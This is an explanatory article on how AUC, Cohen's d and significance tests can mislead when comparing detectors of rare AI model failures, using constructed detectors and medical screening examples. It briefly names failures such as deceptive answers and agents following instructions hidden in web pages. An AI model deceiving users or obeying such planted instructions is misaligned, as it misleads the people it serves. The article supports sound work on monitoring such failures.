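# Why AUC, effect sizes and significance tests can mislead when comparing detectors for rare model failures

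## How failure detectors are scored and compared

A failure detector is a program that scores each output or action of an AI model, with a higher score meaning that a failure is more likely. A chatbot may fail by confidently stating something false, which researchers call a hallucination, or by giving a deceptive answer. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may fail by calling a tool with the wrong arguments or following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. Nobody can read everything a busy model produces, so operators have a detector score all of it and check only what scores high.

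Operators usually have to choose among several detectors for the same failure. Published comparisons mostly use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), Cohen's d or the p-value of a significance test. Each of these statistics summarizes, in one number, some aspect of how the scores of failures differ from the scores of all other cases. But an operator needs to know how many failures a detector catches, and how many false alarms it raises, when it produces no more alerts than the available staff can handle. All of these figures are computed from the same list of cases, each with a score and a true label.

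Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, compiled such lists for wrong tool calls by 18 language models, with 750 test tasks per model. Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output). An automatic checker labelled every call as correct or as one of six kinds of error, including an invented tool name, a missing argument, and a wrong value of the right type. Yeats and colleagues trained the probe to give high scores to wrong calls, which are called the positive class because they are what the detector has to find.

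### From scores to alerts

A score leads to an alert only once somebody picks a threshold, the score at or above which the detector raises one. Take an invented case of 1,000 tool calls, 100 of them wrong, and a threshold that produces 115 alerts:

| | Failures | Non-failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| No alert | 30 | 855 | 885 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all scored cases that are failures, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall, often called the true positive rate, or sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of failures that raise an alert, 70 of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of non-failures that raise an alert, 45 of 900, or 5%. Recall and the false positive rate together make up the operating point, which usually changes with the threshold. Precision is the share of alerts that are real failures, 70 of 115, or about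 61%.

Recall and the false positive rate each stay inside one column of the table. Precision runs along a row and mixes the two columns, so it depends on how many failures there were to begin with. Out of N cases, N × prevalence × recall are failures that raise an alert, and N × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate are false alarms. Precision is the number of caught failures over the number of all alerts, and N cancels:

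precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Suppose the operator moves this detector to a better model that gets only 5% of its calls wrong, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Precision is then (0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.035 / 0.0825, or about 42%.

### The ROC curve and its area

Lowering the threshold can only add alerts, so it never reduces recall or the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, over all thresholds. It starts at the bottom left, where nothing raises an alert, and ends at the top right, where everything does. If a detector scores at random, its curve roughly follows the diagonal between those corners, and the area beneath the diagonal is 0.5. The curve for a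 detector that scores every failure above every non-failure goes straight up the left edge and then along the top, so the area beneath it is 1.

A much-used account of what the area means comes from radiology. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked through one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 neurological patients, 51 with disease and 58 without. The reader had placed each image on a five-step scale from definitely normal (1) to definitely abnormal (5). If the diseased patients play the part of failures, each step on the scale can serve as a threshold:

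| Rating | Diseased | Healthy | Recall with threshold here | False positive rate with threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 86% | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 94% | 43% |
| 1 | 3 | 33 | 100% | 100% |

Joining these points with straight lines, starting from the bottom left corner, gives an area of 0.893 under the lines. Hanley and McNeil got the same figure without a curve by, in effect, pairing every diseased patient with every healthy one, which makes 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. A pair scored 1 if the diseased patient had the higher rating and 0.5 if the ratings tied. The scores added up to 2,642, and 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893.

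The reason the two methods agree is easiest to see when there are no ties. As the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest, it passes the cases one at a time. Each failure moves the curve one step up, and each non-failure moves it one step to the right, adding a thin column to the area. The column's height is the recall reached so far, which is the share of failures that outscore that non-failure. Each column's width is 1 divided by the number of non-failures, so the total area is the average of those shares, which is the chance that a random failure outscores a random non-failure. When a failure and a non-failure tie, the curve moves up and right at once, along a diagonal that cuts a small rectangle in half, so the tie counts as half a point.

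Hanley and McNeil stress that none of this depends on the shape of the score distributions. Coarse scores do affect the measured area, though. Joining the points from the same five-step ratings with straight lines gave an area of 0.893, while fitting a smooth curve gave 0.911, because straight lines between a few points run below a smooth arc.

Statisticians had been counting such pairs since the 1940s, to test whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. The Mann-Whitney U statistic is the number of points in the count above, so

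AUC = U / (number of failures × number of non-failures)

AUC can be computed without forming the pairs. *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) gives the usual shortcut, which is to rank all cases from the lowest score to the highest, add up the ranks of one class (here the failures), and subtract n(n + 1)/2, where n is the size of that class. Dividing the result, U, by the number of pairs gives AUC. If two failures hold ranks 2 and 4 among four cases, U is 6 − 3 = 3 and AUC is 3/4. Counting the pairs directly gives the same result, since the failure has the higher score in three of the four.

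### Cohen's d and the p-value

Cohen's d works with averages instead of ranks. It is the mean score of the failures minus the mean score of the non-failures, over the pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean of failures − mean of non-failures) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here n₁ and s₁ are the number of failures and the standard deviation of their scores, and n₀ and s₀ are the same for non-failures. The larger class has more weight in s, so when failures are few, s is close to s₀. If failures score 0.62 on average, non-failures score 0.50 on average and s is 0.15, then d is 0.8.

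The customary labels for d come from psychology, where Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen wanted "medium" to be a difference that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. He set "small" noticeably below that but not so low as to be trivial, and "large" the same distance above, and he acknowledged choosing the values subjectively. If both classes have normal distributions with equal spread, d determines the AUC, and the labels correspond to AUCs of about 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71.

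A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that the score can't help distinguish failures from non-failures. For a difference in mean scores, the null hypothesis is that both classes have the same true mean. For an AUC, it is that a failure is as likely to score below a non-failure as above it, so the true AUC is 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. With 51 diseased and 58 healthy patients and ratings unrelated to disease, the AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.056 (the square root of (109 + 1) / (12 × 51 × 58), ignoring ties). The observed AUC of 0.893 is about seven standard deviations above 0.5, so the p-value is extremely small.

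A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis or against one of the test's other assumptions. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values* presents principles that the American Statistical Association approved in January 2016, several of which warn against reading more into a p-value than that. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size or importance of an effect. Even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough. With 5,000 failures and 5,000 non-failures, for example, an AUC of 0.52 has a p-value below 0.001. A large effect in a small sample may not produce a small p-value. These limits do not make significance tests worthless, and a later ASA task force defended them as important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

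A p-value for an AUC above 0.5 concerns only one detector. Comparing the AUCs of two detectors requires a separate test that allows for the sampling error in both. Hanley and McNeil estimated a standard error of 0.032 for their reader's AUC of 0.893, so a second reader with an AUC of 0.91 on a similar number of patients would not have been clearly better.

Research on model failures often reports these statistics together. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability a model places on the correct answer as it begins to reply. They reported AUCs between 0.816 and 0.935 for this quantity across nine models, with hallucination as the positive class. In one of those models, they also compared 128 hallucinations of a particular kind with 840 correct answers. They measured how concentrated the probability was on a single wording of the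 correct answer, and reported a Cohen's d of 2.98 and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for the difference between the two groups.

### Why researchers use these summaries

Reporting one operating point per detector, the obvious alternative to AUC and Cohen's d, can leave it unclear which detector is better. *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Bradley, 1997) describes this problem for machine learning. If detector A has a recall of 70% at a false positive rate of 5%, and detector B has 80% at 9%, neither is better on both rates, and the two points don't show whether A would also reach 80% at 9% with a lower threshold. A sensible threshold also depends on how much harm a missed failure and a false alarm do, and researchers rarely know either. AUC and Cohen's d don't require a threshold. After comparing six learning algorithms on six medical datasets, Bradley recommended AUC over accuracy (the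 share of all cases classified correctly) for people who want a single number.

AUC also does not change with prevalence, as long as any added non-failures resemble the existing ones. If a researcher copies every non-failure in a test set ten times, the number of pairs grows tenfold, but so does the number of pairs in which the failure scores higher, so the ratio stays the same. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) makes the same point about ranks, noting that extra negatives can shift the rank of every positive and that AUC rescales the ranks to remove this shift. Researchers who study rare failures can therefore use a test set with as many failures as non-failures and still estimate the AUC that would apply in deployment.

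Yeats and colleagues chose AUC partly because their 18 models made errors at different rates, and a measure that depends on the error rate would have made the probes harder to compare. They also reported the false positive rate at 90% recall and the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the error rate and is usually estimated by average precision.

Different detectors seldom score cases on the same scale. One may produce probabilities between 0 and 1, and another an unbounded sum of activations. Cohen's d removes the unit of measurement. AUC goes further because it depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) notes this property and says that AUC therefore measures *potential* predictive ability.

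### Three questions about a detector

"Is this detector any good?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

A significance test is a reasonable way to check whether a detector's score carries any signal, for example when a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain some trace of deception. The result is either "yes" or "not shown", and even a weak detector can get a "yes".

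AUC directly measures how well a detector ranks overall, because it is the probability that the detector scores a random failure above a random non-failure, with all such pairs counting equally. Cohen's d measures this approximately and depends more on the shape of the score distributions.

Judging which detector is more useful in practice requires each detector's recall and false positive rate at the threshold the operator will set, and an estimate of prevalence in deployment to convert them into precision. Medicine has long separated this question from the question of ranking. *Receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) plots* (1993), a paper on laboratory tests, distinguishes a test's accuracy, meaning how well it sorts patients into the right groups, from the practical value of the information, and treats ROC plots as an index of accuracy.

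## A constructed example with 100 failures in 10,000 outputs

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are failures, so prevalence is 1%. Three detectors, A, B and C, score all 10,000. For each detector, the scores of the 9,900 non-failures follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detectors differ only in how they score the failures.

Non-failures have the same score distribution under all three detectors, so a given false positive rate requires the same threshold for each. About 5% of a standard normal distribution lies above 1.645, 1% above 2.326 and 0.1% above 3.090. With 9,900 non-failures, those thresholds produce on average 495, 99 and about 10 false alarms, though the counts in a real batch of 10,000 outputs would vary around these averages.

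### Detector A: an AUC of 0.92

Detector A's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with a mean of 2 for failures and 0 for other outputs. Cohen's d is therefore 2, well above the 0.8 that Cohen labelled large.

The AUC follows from d in three steps. Draw one failure and one non-failure at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference between two independent normal scores is itself normal, with a mean equal to the gap between the class means and a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. For A, that is a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The failure outscores the non-failure when the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is Φ(2/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution lying below x. For any two normal classes with equal spread, the same steps give

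AUC = Φ(d/√2)

With d = 2 this is Φ(1.414), or 0.92.

A's recall at a threshold t is Φ(2 − t). At the 1% threshold, Φ(2 − 2.326) = Φ(−0.326) = 0.372. Precision comes from the counts:

| False positive rate | Recall | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 64 | 495 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 37 | 99 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 14 | 10 | 0.58 |

Few people would guess from an AUC of 0.92 how many failures this detector misses. An operator who can tolerate 99 false alarms misses 63 of the 100 failures. An operator who wants most alerts to be real needs a setting close to the last row, and misses 86.

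Real data can give similar results. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) used records of mental health visits to predict which patients would harm themselves within 90 days. In a sample of one million visits, 0.46% of which had that outcome, a logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.867. At a threshold meant to flag the riskiest 5% of visits, its recall was 52% and its precision was just under 5%.

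A's precision is low mostly because failures are rare. In a test set with as many failures as non-failures, its precision at a 5% false positive rate would be 93% instead of 11%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, shows a similar drop for a weaker instrument with an AUC of 0.70. About 70% of its "high-risk" flags are correct if half the people go on to offend, but only about 10% are correct if 3% do.

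Low prevalence lowers the precision of both detectors but leaves recall unchanged, so it does not by itself change their order at a fixed false positive rate. Detector B shows that an operator still cannot safely pick the detector with the highest AUC and expect only lower precision from it.

### Detector B: a lower AUC and more failures caught

Detector B identifies one kind of failure almost perfectly but can't detect the other kind. Half the failures have scores with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and the other half have the same score distribution as non-failures. A tool-call detector might behave this way if it reliably flagged calls to tools that don't exist but couldn't tell a plausible wrong value from a right one.

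Under B, a failure from the first half outscores a random non-failure with probability Φ(6/√2), which is 1 to four decimal places, and a failure from the second half does so with probability 0.5. B's AUC is the average of the two, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, far below A's 0.92.

Recall works the same way. At any threshold up to about 3, B catches practically all of the first half, plus a share of the second half equal to the false positive rate. Here are both detectors at the three thresholds:

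| False positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.9% | 52.5% | 11% | 10% |
| 1% | 37.2% | 50.5% | 27% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 13.8% | 50.0% | 58% | 83% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, A catches about 11 more failures than B. At 1%, B catches about 13 more than A, and at 0.1% it catches more than three times as many. The two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of just under 2.5%, or roughly 240 false alarms, where both detectors have a recall of about 51%. B has the higher recall below that rate and A above it.

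To catch 75 of the 100 failures, however, an operator using B would have to lower the threshold until half of all non-failures raised an alert, producing 4,950 false alarms. A would produce about 915. Which detector is better therefore depends on how many alerts the operator can check and how much harm a missed failure would do.

A still has a much higher AUC than B, 0.92 compared with 0.75. NCSS's *Comparing Two ROC Curves*, a manual for statistical software, describes AUC as the average recall across all possible false positive rates. Each rate gets equal weight, so the range from 0 to 2.5%, where B leads, makes up only a fortieth of the average. A's lead at higher rates adds about 0.175 to the gap in AUC, and B's lead at lower rates subtracts only about 0.003, which leaves a gap of about 0.17.

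Most of that gap comes from thresholds that no operator would choose. Only about 0.007 of A's net lead of 0.171 comes from false positive rates below 10%. The other 96% comes from higher rates, where reviewers would have to check at least 990 false alarms to find at most 100 failures. In this example, AUC mostly reflects how the detectors would perform if someone reviewed thousands of harmless outputs.

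Averaging recall over narrower ranges of false positive rates makes the problem visible but doesn't remove it. *Deep ROC Analysis and AUC as Balanced Average Accuracy* does this for a classifier with an AUC of 82%. The classifier's average recall is 67% over the lowest third of false positive rates, 84% over the middle third and 94% over the highest. Even the lowest third includes false positive rates up to 33%, which would mean more than 3,200 false alarms in the constructed example.

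AUC can be misleading when two detectors' ROC curves cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, listed this among AUC's well-known disadvantages before describing one he considered more serious. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) states that a bigger area means a better test provided the curves do not cross. If one detector's curve lies above the other's at every false positive rate, the detector with the higher AUC is the better one whatever threshold the operator sets.

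Two detectors with the same AUC can also suit very different uses. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, plots two ROC curves with equal AUC. When the false positive rate must stay below 10%, one classifier can reach 80% recall and the other only 50%. The book recommends being sceptical of AUC and looking at the shape of the curve. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial, says that comparing whole curves is ideal but quickly becomes cumbersome with many models, which is a fair explanation of why AUC stays in use. It recommends also looking at other measures taken from the ROC curve.

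B is an extreme case. Real detectors rarely split failures so cleanly, and a researcher who plotted B's scores would immediately see the two clumps. But the crossing requires only that some failures stand out sharply and others barely stand out, while a rival detector does moderately well on all of them. Average precision, another one-number summary, is higher for B than for A at this prevalence.

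### Two values of Cohen's d for one detector

Cohen's d for A is 2 whatever the proportion of failures, because both classes have a standard deviation of 1 and so the pooled standard deviation is always 1. For B, the two classes have different standard deviations, so d depends heavily on the proportion of failures.

B's failures have a mean of 3, halfway between 0 and 6. Their variance has two parts: 1 from the spread inside each half, and 9 because each half sits 3 points away from the overall mean. The total is 10, against a variance of 1 for non-failures. The pooled variance weights these two numbers by class size:

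| Test set | Pooled variance | Cohen's d | AUC implied by Φ(d/√2) | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 failures, 9,900 non-failures | 1.09 | 2.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Equal numbers of each | 5.50 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Both rows describe the same detector. In the first row, non-failures make up 99% of the cases, so their small variance dominates the pooled figure and the wide scatter among failures barely affects it. In the second row, failures count for half.

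However, B has the higher d at 1% prevalence (2.87 against 2), while A has the higher d in a balanced sample (2 against 1.28). Two research groups could test the same pair of detectors, report d correctly and recommend different ones, only because one group had assembled more failures. In the first row, the detector with the higher d is also the better one at low false positive rates, but this is a coincidence. B would still have the higher d if the operator planned to work at a 5% false positive rate, where A is better.

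Both conversions to AUC come out too high. The formula Φ(d/√2) assumes two normal distributions with equal spread, and B's failures satisfy neither condition. Allowing for unequal spread, by dividing the gap in means by the square root of the summed variances, gives Φ(3/√11), which is still 0.82. The error comes from the non-normal shape of B's failure scores. Failures scoring around 6 raise the mean of the whole class, which has the same effect in the formula as moving every failure up a little.

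If the recognizable failures scored around 12 instead of 6, the mean failure score would increase, and B's d at 1% prevalence would rise from 2.87 to about 5.1. B's AUC would remain 0.75 and its recall at a 1% false positive rate would remain about 50%, because both depend on ranking and those failures already ranked above nearly every non-failure.

It is easy to convert d to AUC without noticing the assumptions. The R function *diff_to_cles*, for instance, takes d and returns Φ(d/√2) as the probability of superiority, another name for AUC. The value of d doesn't show the shape of the distributions behind it, so the user has to check that separately. Some researchers recommend reporting AUC itself as the effect size when comparing groups. *The ROC area under the curve (or mean ridit) as an effect-size* lists insensitivity to base rates among its advantages, and on this point AUC is clearly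 the better of the two statistics. But AUC still ranks A above B, even for an operator who can handle only 99 false alarms.

### Detector C: a tiny p-value and three failures caught

Detector C gives failures a mean score of 0.4, with the same standard deviation of 1. Its d is 0.4, between Cohen's benchmarks for small and medium effects, and its AUC is Φ(0.283), or 0.61.

The usual test for a difference between two means is the t-test. Its statistic is d multiplied by a term that depends only on the class sizes:

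t = d × √(n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀))

Here n₁ = 100 is the number of failures and n₀ = 9,900 is the number of non-failures. The fraction is 990,000 / 10,000 = 99 and its square root is 9.95, so t = 0.4 × 9.95 = 3.98. If C's scores carried no information, a t at least that far from zero in either direction would occur about 7 times in 100,000, so the p-value is below 0.0001.

C's recall at a 1% false positive rate is Φ(0.4 − 2.326) = Φ(−1.926), or 2.7%. It catches about 3 of the 100 failures and raises 99 false alarms. Random scores would catch 1 failure on average. To find half of the failures, an operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.4 and accept about 3,400 false alarms.

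C's scores carry some information about failures, as the p-value indicates, but the p-value also depends on the sample size. With ten times as many cases of each class, t would be about 12.6 and p below 10⁻³⁰, but C would still catch 2.7% of failures at a 1% false positive rate.

### Why extra non-failures soon stop helping

The 100 failures limit most of the statistics above, even in a test set of 10,000 outputs. The fraction n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀) equals n₁, the number of failures, multiplied by the share of outputs that are non-failures. That share is below 1, so the fraction is smaller than the number of failures, however many non-failures a researcher adds. By the same argument, it is smaller than the number of non-failures, so it can never exceed the size of the smaller class.

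The uncertainty of an AUC behaves in a similar way. Hanley and McNeil, whose CT readings supplied the worked example of an AUC above, also provided a formula for its standard error, the typical distance between the measured AUC and the true one:

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here θ is the true AUC, Q₁ is the probability that two random failures both outscore one random non-failure, and Q₂ is the probability that one random failure outscores two random non-failures. A researcher who already has data can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ directly. For planning a study, Hanley and McNeil suggested the approximations Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ), which hold exactly for one family of distributions, the negative exponential.

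For an AUC of 0.92, Q₁ is 0.852, Q₂ is 0.882 and θ² is 0.846. With 100 failures and 9,900 non-failures the standard error comes to 0.019. Keeping the 100 failures and varying the number of non-failures gives the following:

| Non-failures | n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀) | t statistic of C | Standard error of an AUC of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2.83 | 0.0203 |
| 900 | 90 | 3.79 | 0.0190 |
| 9,900 | 99 | 3.98 | 0.0188 |
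| 99,900 | 99.9 | 4.00 | 0.0188 |

Increasing the number of non-failures from 9,900 to 99,900 requires labelling 90,000 more outputs but barely reduces the standard error of the AUC. The number of failures affects it much more. With 10 failures among 1,000 outputs, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.059, about three times as large as with 100 failures. A conventional 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.92 would then run from 0.80 to above 1, the maximum possible AUC. Hanley and McNeil found that estimates near 1 have a longer tail towards 0.5, and recommended an asymmetric interval in such cases.

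These standard errors are approximate, and the approximation is rougher when the classes are very unequal. With many non-failures, we know almost exactly what share of them each failure outscores, and the AUC is the average of those shares. Its standard error is therefore the standard deviation of the shares divided by the square root of the number of failures. For A, the shares have a standard deviation of 0.13, so the standard error is about 0.013 with 100 failures and 0.041 with 10. The planning formula's values for A were too large. For B, half the shares are near 1 and the rest lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so they vary much more, and the standard error with 100 failures is 0.032. The planning formula gives 0.028, which is slightly too small. Estimating Q₁ and Q₂ from the data avoids both errors.

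Minus and colleagues tested whether rarity itself makes AUC unreliable. They built simulated datasets of 5,000 to 1,000,000 patients from the mental health records, with event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%, and repeated each combination 2,500 times. In every dataset they trained a prediction model, estimated its AUC by cross-validation (holding out each part of the data in turn) and compared the estimate with the model's performance on 1.6 million new cases. The errors depended on the number of events, not the event rate. With about 1,837 events, the bias was effectively zero at all three rates.

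That number is too strict as a minimum for testing a finished detector. Minus and colleagues trained models with around 150 predictors on the same small samples, and logistic regression did worst when it had fewer events than predictors. If a detector's scores are already fixed, the share of correctly ordered pairs in a random sample is right on average even with 10 failures, though very imprecise. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems based on logistic regression*, which is about testing existing medical scores on new patients, mentions 100 events as the value suggested in earlier literature. The 100 failures in the constructed example are a reasonable number for estimating AUC, but they may not be enough to choose between two detectors.

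### Testing the difference between two AUCs

Researchers normally run competing detectors on the same outputs, so their AUCs are correlated. *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide to the statistics program MedCalc, explains that hard-to-classify cases tend to get ambiguous scores from both tests. A batch with many hard cases lowers both AUCs together, so the difference between them varies less than their separate standard errors suggest. Researchers who ignore this correlation overestimate the uncertainty of the difference and may miss a real difference.

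An early remedy, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), estimated the correlation from a table that assumed normal distributions. The standard method today comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, and needs no such assumption. It uses the shares described above. For each failure, one computes the share of non-failures it outscores under each detector, and for each non-failure, the share of failures that outscore it. How those shares vary from case to case gives the variance of each AUC, and how they vary together gives the covariance. The test statistic is

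z = (AUC₁ − AUC₂) / √(variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance)

The null hypothesis is that the two detectors have equal true AUCs, so a small p-value is evidence that one ranks outputs better overall than the other.

The AUC gap between A and B is 0.171, and their standard errors are 0.013 and 0.032. If the detectors' scores are independent within each class, the standard error of the difference is about 0.035 and z is about 4.9. In the worst case, where the two estimates are perfectly negatively correlated, the standard error would be 0.045 and z would be 3.8. So however the two sets of scores are related, A would be significantly better by DeLong's test on a typical batch (p < 0.001), even though B would catch more failures at every false positive rate below 2.5%.

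A non-significant result can mislead just as badly. Suppose the rival to B is a detector like A, but with failures centred on 0.95 instead of 2. Its AUC is also 0.75, so the null hypothesis is true and DeLong's test will usually find no significant difference, no matter how many outputs a researcher labels. At a 1% false positive rate, the rival catches 8 or 9 failures and B catches 50. Hanley and McNeil knew that two curves can cross and enclose the same area. They referred readers who want to know whether the curves differ at all to a test that compares both the distance between the means and the ratio of the variances of the underlying normal distributions. Even that test would not show which curve is higher at the threshold in use.

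Comparisons based on few failures can also miss real differences between detectors. Hanley and McNeil calculated that detecting a true difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 with 80% probability takes 176 diseased and 176 healthy patients for each curve, if each curve has its own patients and the test is one-sided at the 5% level. Testing both methods on the same patients reduces the requirement. If a study with 20 failures finds no significant difference between two detectors with those AUCs, the result mostly reflects the small number of failures.

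One can instead compare recall directly at the false positive rate the operator intends to use, but the shortage of failures also limits this comparison. At a 1% false positive rate, B's recall exceeds A's by 13 percentage points, but with 100 failures the standard error of that difference is about 7 points if the detectors miss failures independently of each other. The p-value would typically be around 0.06. If the operator intends to use this rate, a researcher could easily have overwhelming evidence that A has the higher AUC but only suggestive evidence that B is better at the intended rate. At 0.1%, the difference is 36 points with a standard error of 6, so 100 failures are easily enough to show that B has higher recall.

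Additional non-failures also become useful again at low false positive rates. Only about 10 of the 9,900 non-failures score above the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate, and a count of 10 varies by about 3 from one sample to the next, so the measured rate is uncertain by nearly a third of its value. With 990 non-failures, a researcher would expect about one false alarm at that threshold and would often see none, so they could not reliably distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

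## Large effects and small p-values in medical markers and hallucination signals

Detector C in the constructed example had a p-value below 0.0001 but caught only about 3 in every 100 failures. Medicine has many real markers like it. A marker is anything measurable about a person that might reveal or predict a disease, such as a protein in the blood or a history of taking a certain drug. Researchers often report that a marker has a strong, statistically significant association with a disease, and readers may assume that the marker can identify the people who have the disease.

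### Odds ratios in medical screening

Epidemiologists usually express an association as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 25% means odds of 1/3. For a yes-or-no marker, the odds ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, wrote it in terms of recall and the false positive rate:

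odds ratio = [recall / (1 − recall)] × [(1 − false positive rate) / false positive rate]

One of their examples is oestrogen replacement therapy, which in one form has an odds ratio of about 3 for cancer of the womb lining. Epidemiologists consider that a strong risk factor, but the journal version, *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004), calls a marker with the same odds ratio "a very poor classification tool". If such a marker flags 10% of healthy people, their odds of a positive result are 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9. The odds among people with the disease are three times as high, 1/3, which is a recall of 25%. A marker with an odds ratio of 3 could also find 80% of cases, but it would then flag 57% of healthy people.

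The same formula gives the odds ratio that a more useful marker would need:

| Recall | False positive rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 50% | 1% | 99 |
| 80% | 1% | 396 |

Many markers are measured on a continuous scale. Their odds ratio compares people who are one unit apart, so it depends on the unit. Pepe and colleagues used a unit of two standard deviations among healthy people. If cases and healthy people both have normal distributions with equal spread, the odds ratio per unit is e^(2d), where d is Cohen's d. They judged that markers with an odds ratio below 16 per unit seemed very inaccurate. An odds ratio of 16 corresponds to a d of about 1.4, which is far above Cohen's benchmark for a large effect. Yet a marker of that strength misses 46% of cases when it flags 10% of healthy people, and 83% when it flags 1%.

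Two markers can also have the same odds ratio and differ in usefulness. Pepe and colleagues imagined a screening test that has a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 6% in men, and 94% and 3% in women. The odds ratio is about 507 for both sexes. But the test would raise 600 false alarms among 10,000 healthy men and 300 among 10,000 healthy women. Pepe and colleagues preferred the test's performance in women, since a screening programme for healthy people has to keep false positives extremely low.

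Pepe and colleagues give a real example using CA-19-9 and CA-125, two proteins that can indicate pancreatic cancer. After accounting for CA-19-9, they found that CA-125 still had an odds ratio of 2.54, with a p-value of 0.002. But at a false positive rate of 5%, CA-19-9 alone found 68% of cancers, and the best combination of the two found 71%. Adding a new signal to an existing failure detector could easily produce a similar result, and the p-value alone would make the addition look more worthwhile than it was.

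Pepe and colleagues did not dispute the associations. A drug that triples the risk of a cancer matters to everyone who takes it, even if knowing who took it is a poor way to predict who will get the cancer.

### Average differences in autism research

Psychiatric studies more often report a difference between group means. Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, simulated what such a difference implies for individuals. They drew scores for cases and controls from normal distributions with equal spread and varied the gap between the means. Each group had 20 or 100 people, because most autism studies of cognition or brain imaging have had 15 to 30 per group. They counted how many cases scored within one standard deviation of the control mean, a range that includes 68% of controls.

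The table applies these assumptions to effect sizes that Loth and colleagues took from published meta-analyses. With a threshold halfway between the two means, sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) both equal Φ(d/2).

| Cohen's d | Example | Cases within 1 standard deviation of the control mean | Sensitivity and specificity, threshold halfway | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
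|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Thickness of the cortex | 67% | 54% | 2% |
| 0.5 | Eye-tracking | 62% | 60% | 3% |
| 0.8 | Emotion recognition | 54% | 66% | 6% |
| 1.0 | Inferring what others think | 48% | 69% | 9% |
| 1.66 | None of the areas reviewed | 25% | 80% | 25% |

A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of 50%, and even a d of 1.0 is less than halfway from there to a perfect test. Researchers often accept 80% for both as adequate for diagnosis, which requires a d of 1.66. But 80% specificity would be far too low for detecting failures with 1% prevalence, because about 96% of alerts would be false. Loth and colleagues report that 40% of cases fall within one standard deviation of the control mean at a d of 1.66, but a normal distribution shifted that far gives 25%. Their 40% matches the overlap between the two distributions, which is a different quantity.

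When groups are small, d is very uncertain. For a measured d of 0.5 with 20 people per group, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1, which covers every autism effect in the table. Loth and colleagues found that in that case, the share of cases within one standard deviation of the control mean could be from 35% to 80%. With 100 people per group, the range was 55% to 75%.

They also searched PubMed for autism papers and found that fewer than 5% in each area used the phrase "on average" when reporting such findings. Many wrote that autistic people have some deficit, as though it applied to all of them. The search was crude because it included papers that don't compare group means, but similar wording is familiar in work on language models, where "hallucinations have higher entropy" usually means that their average entropy is higher.

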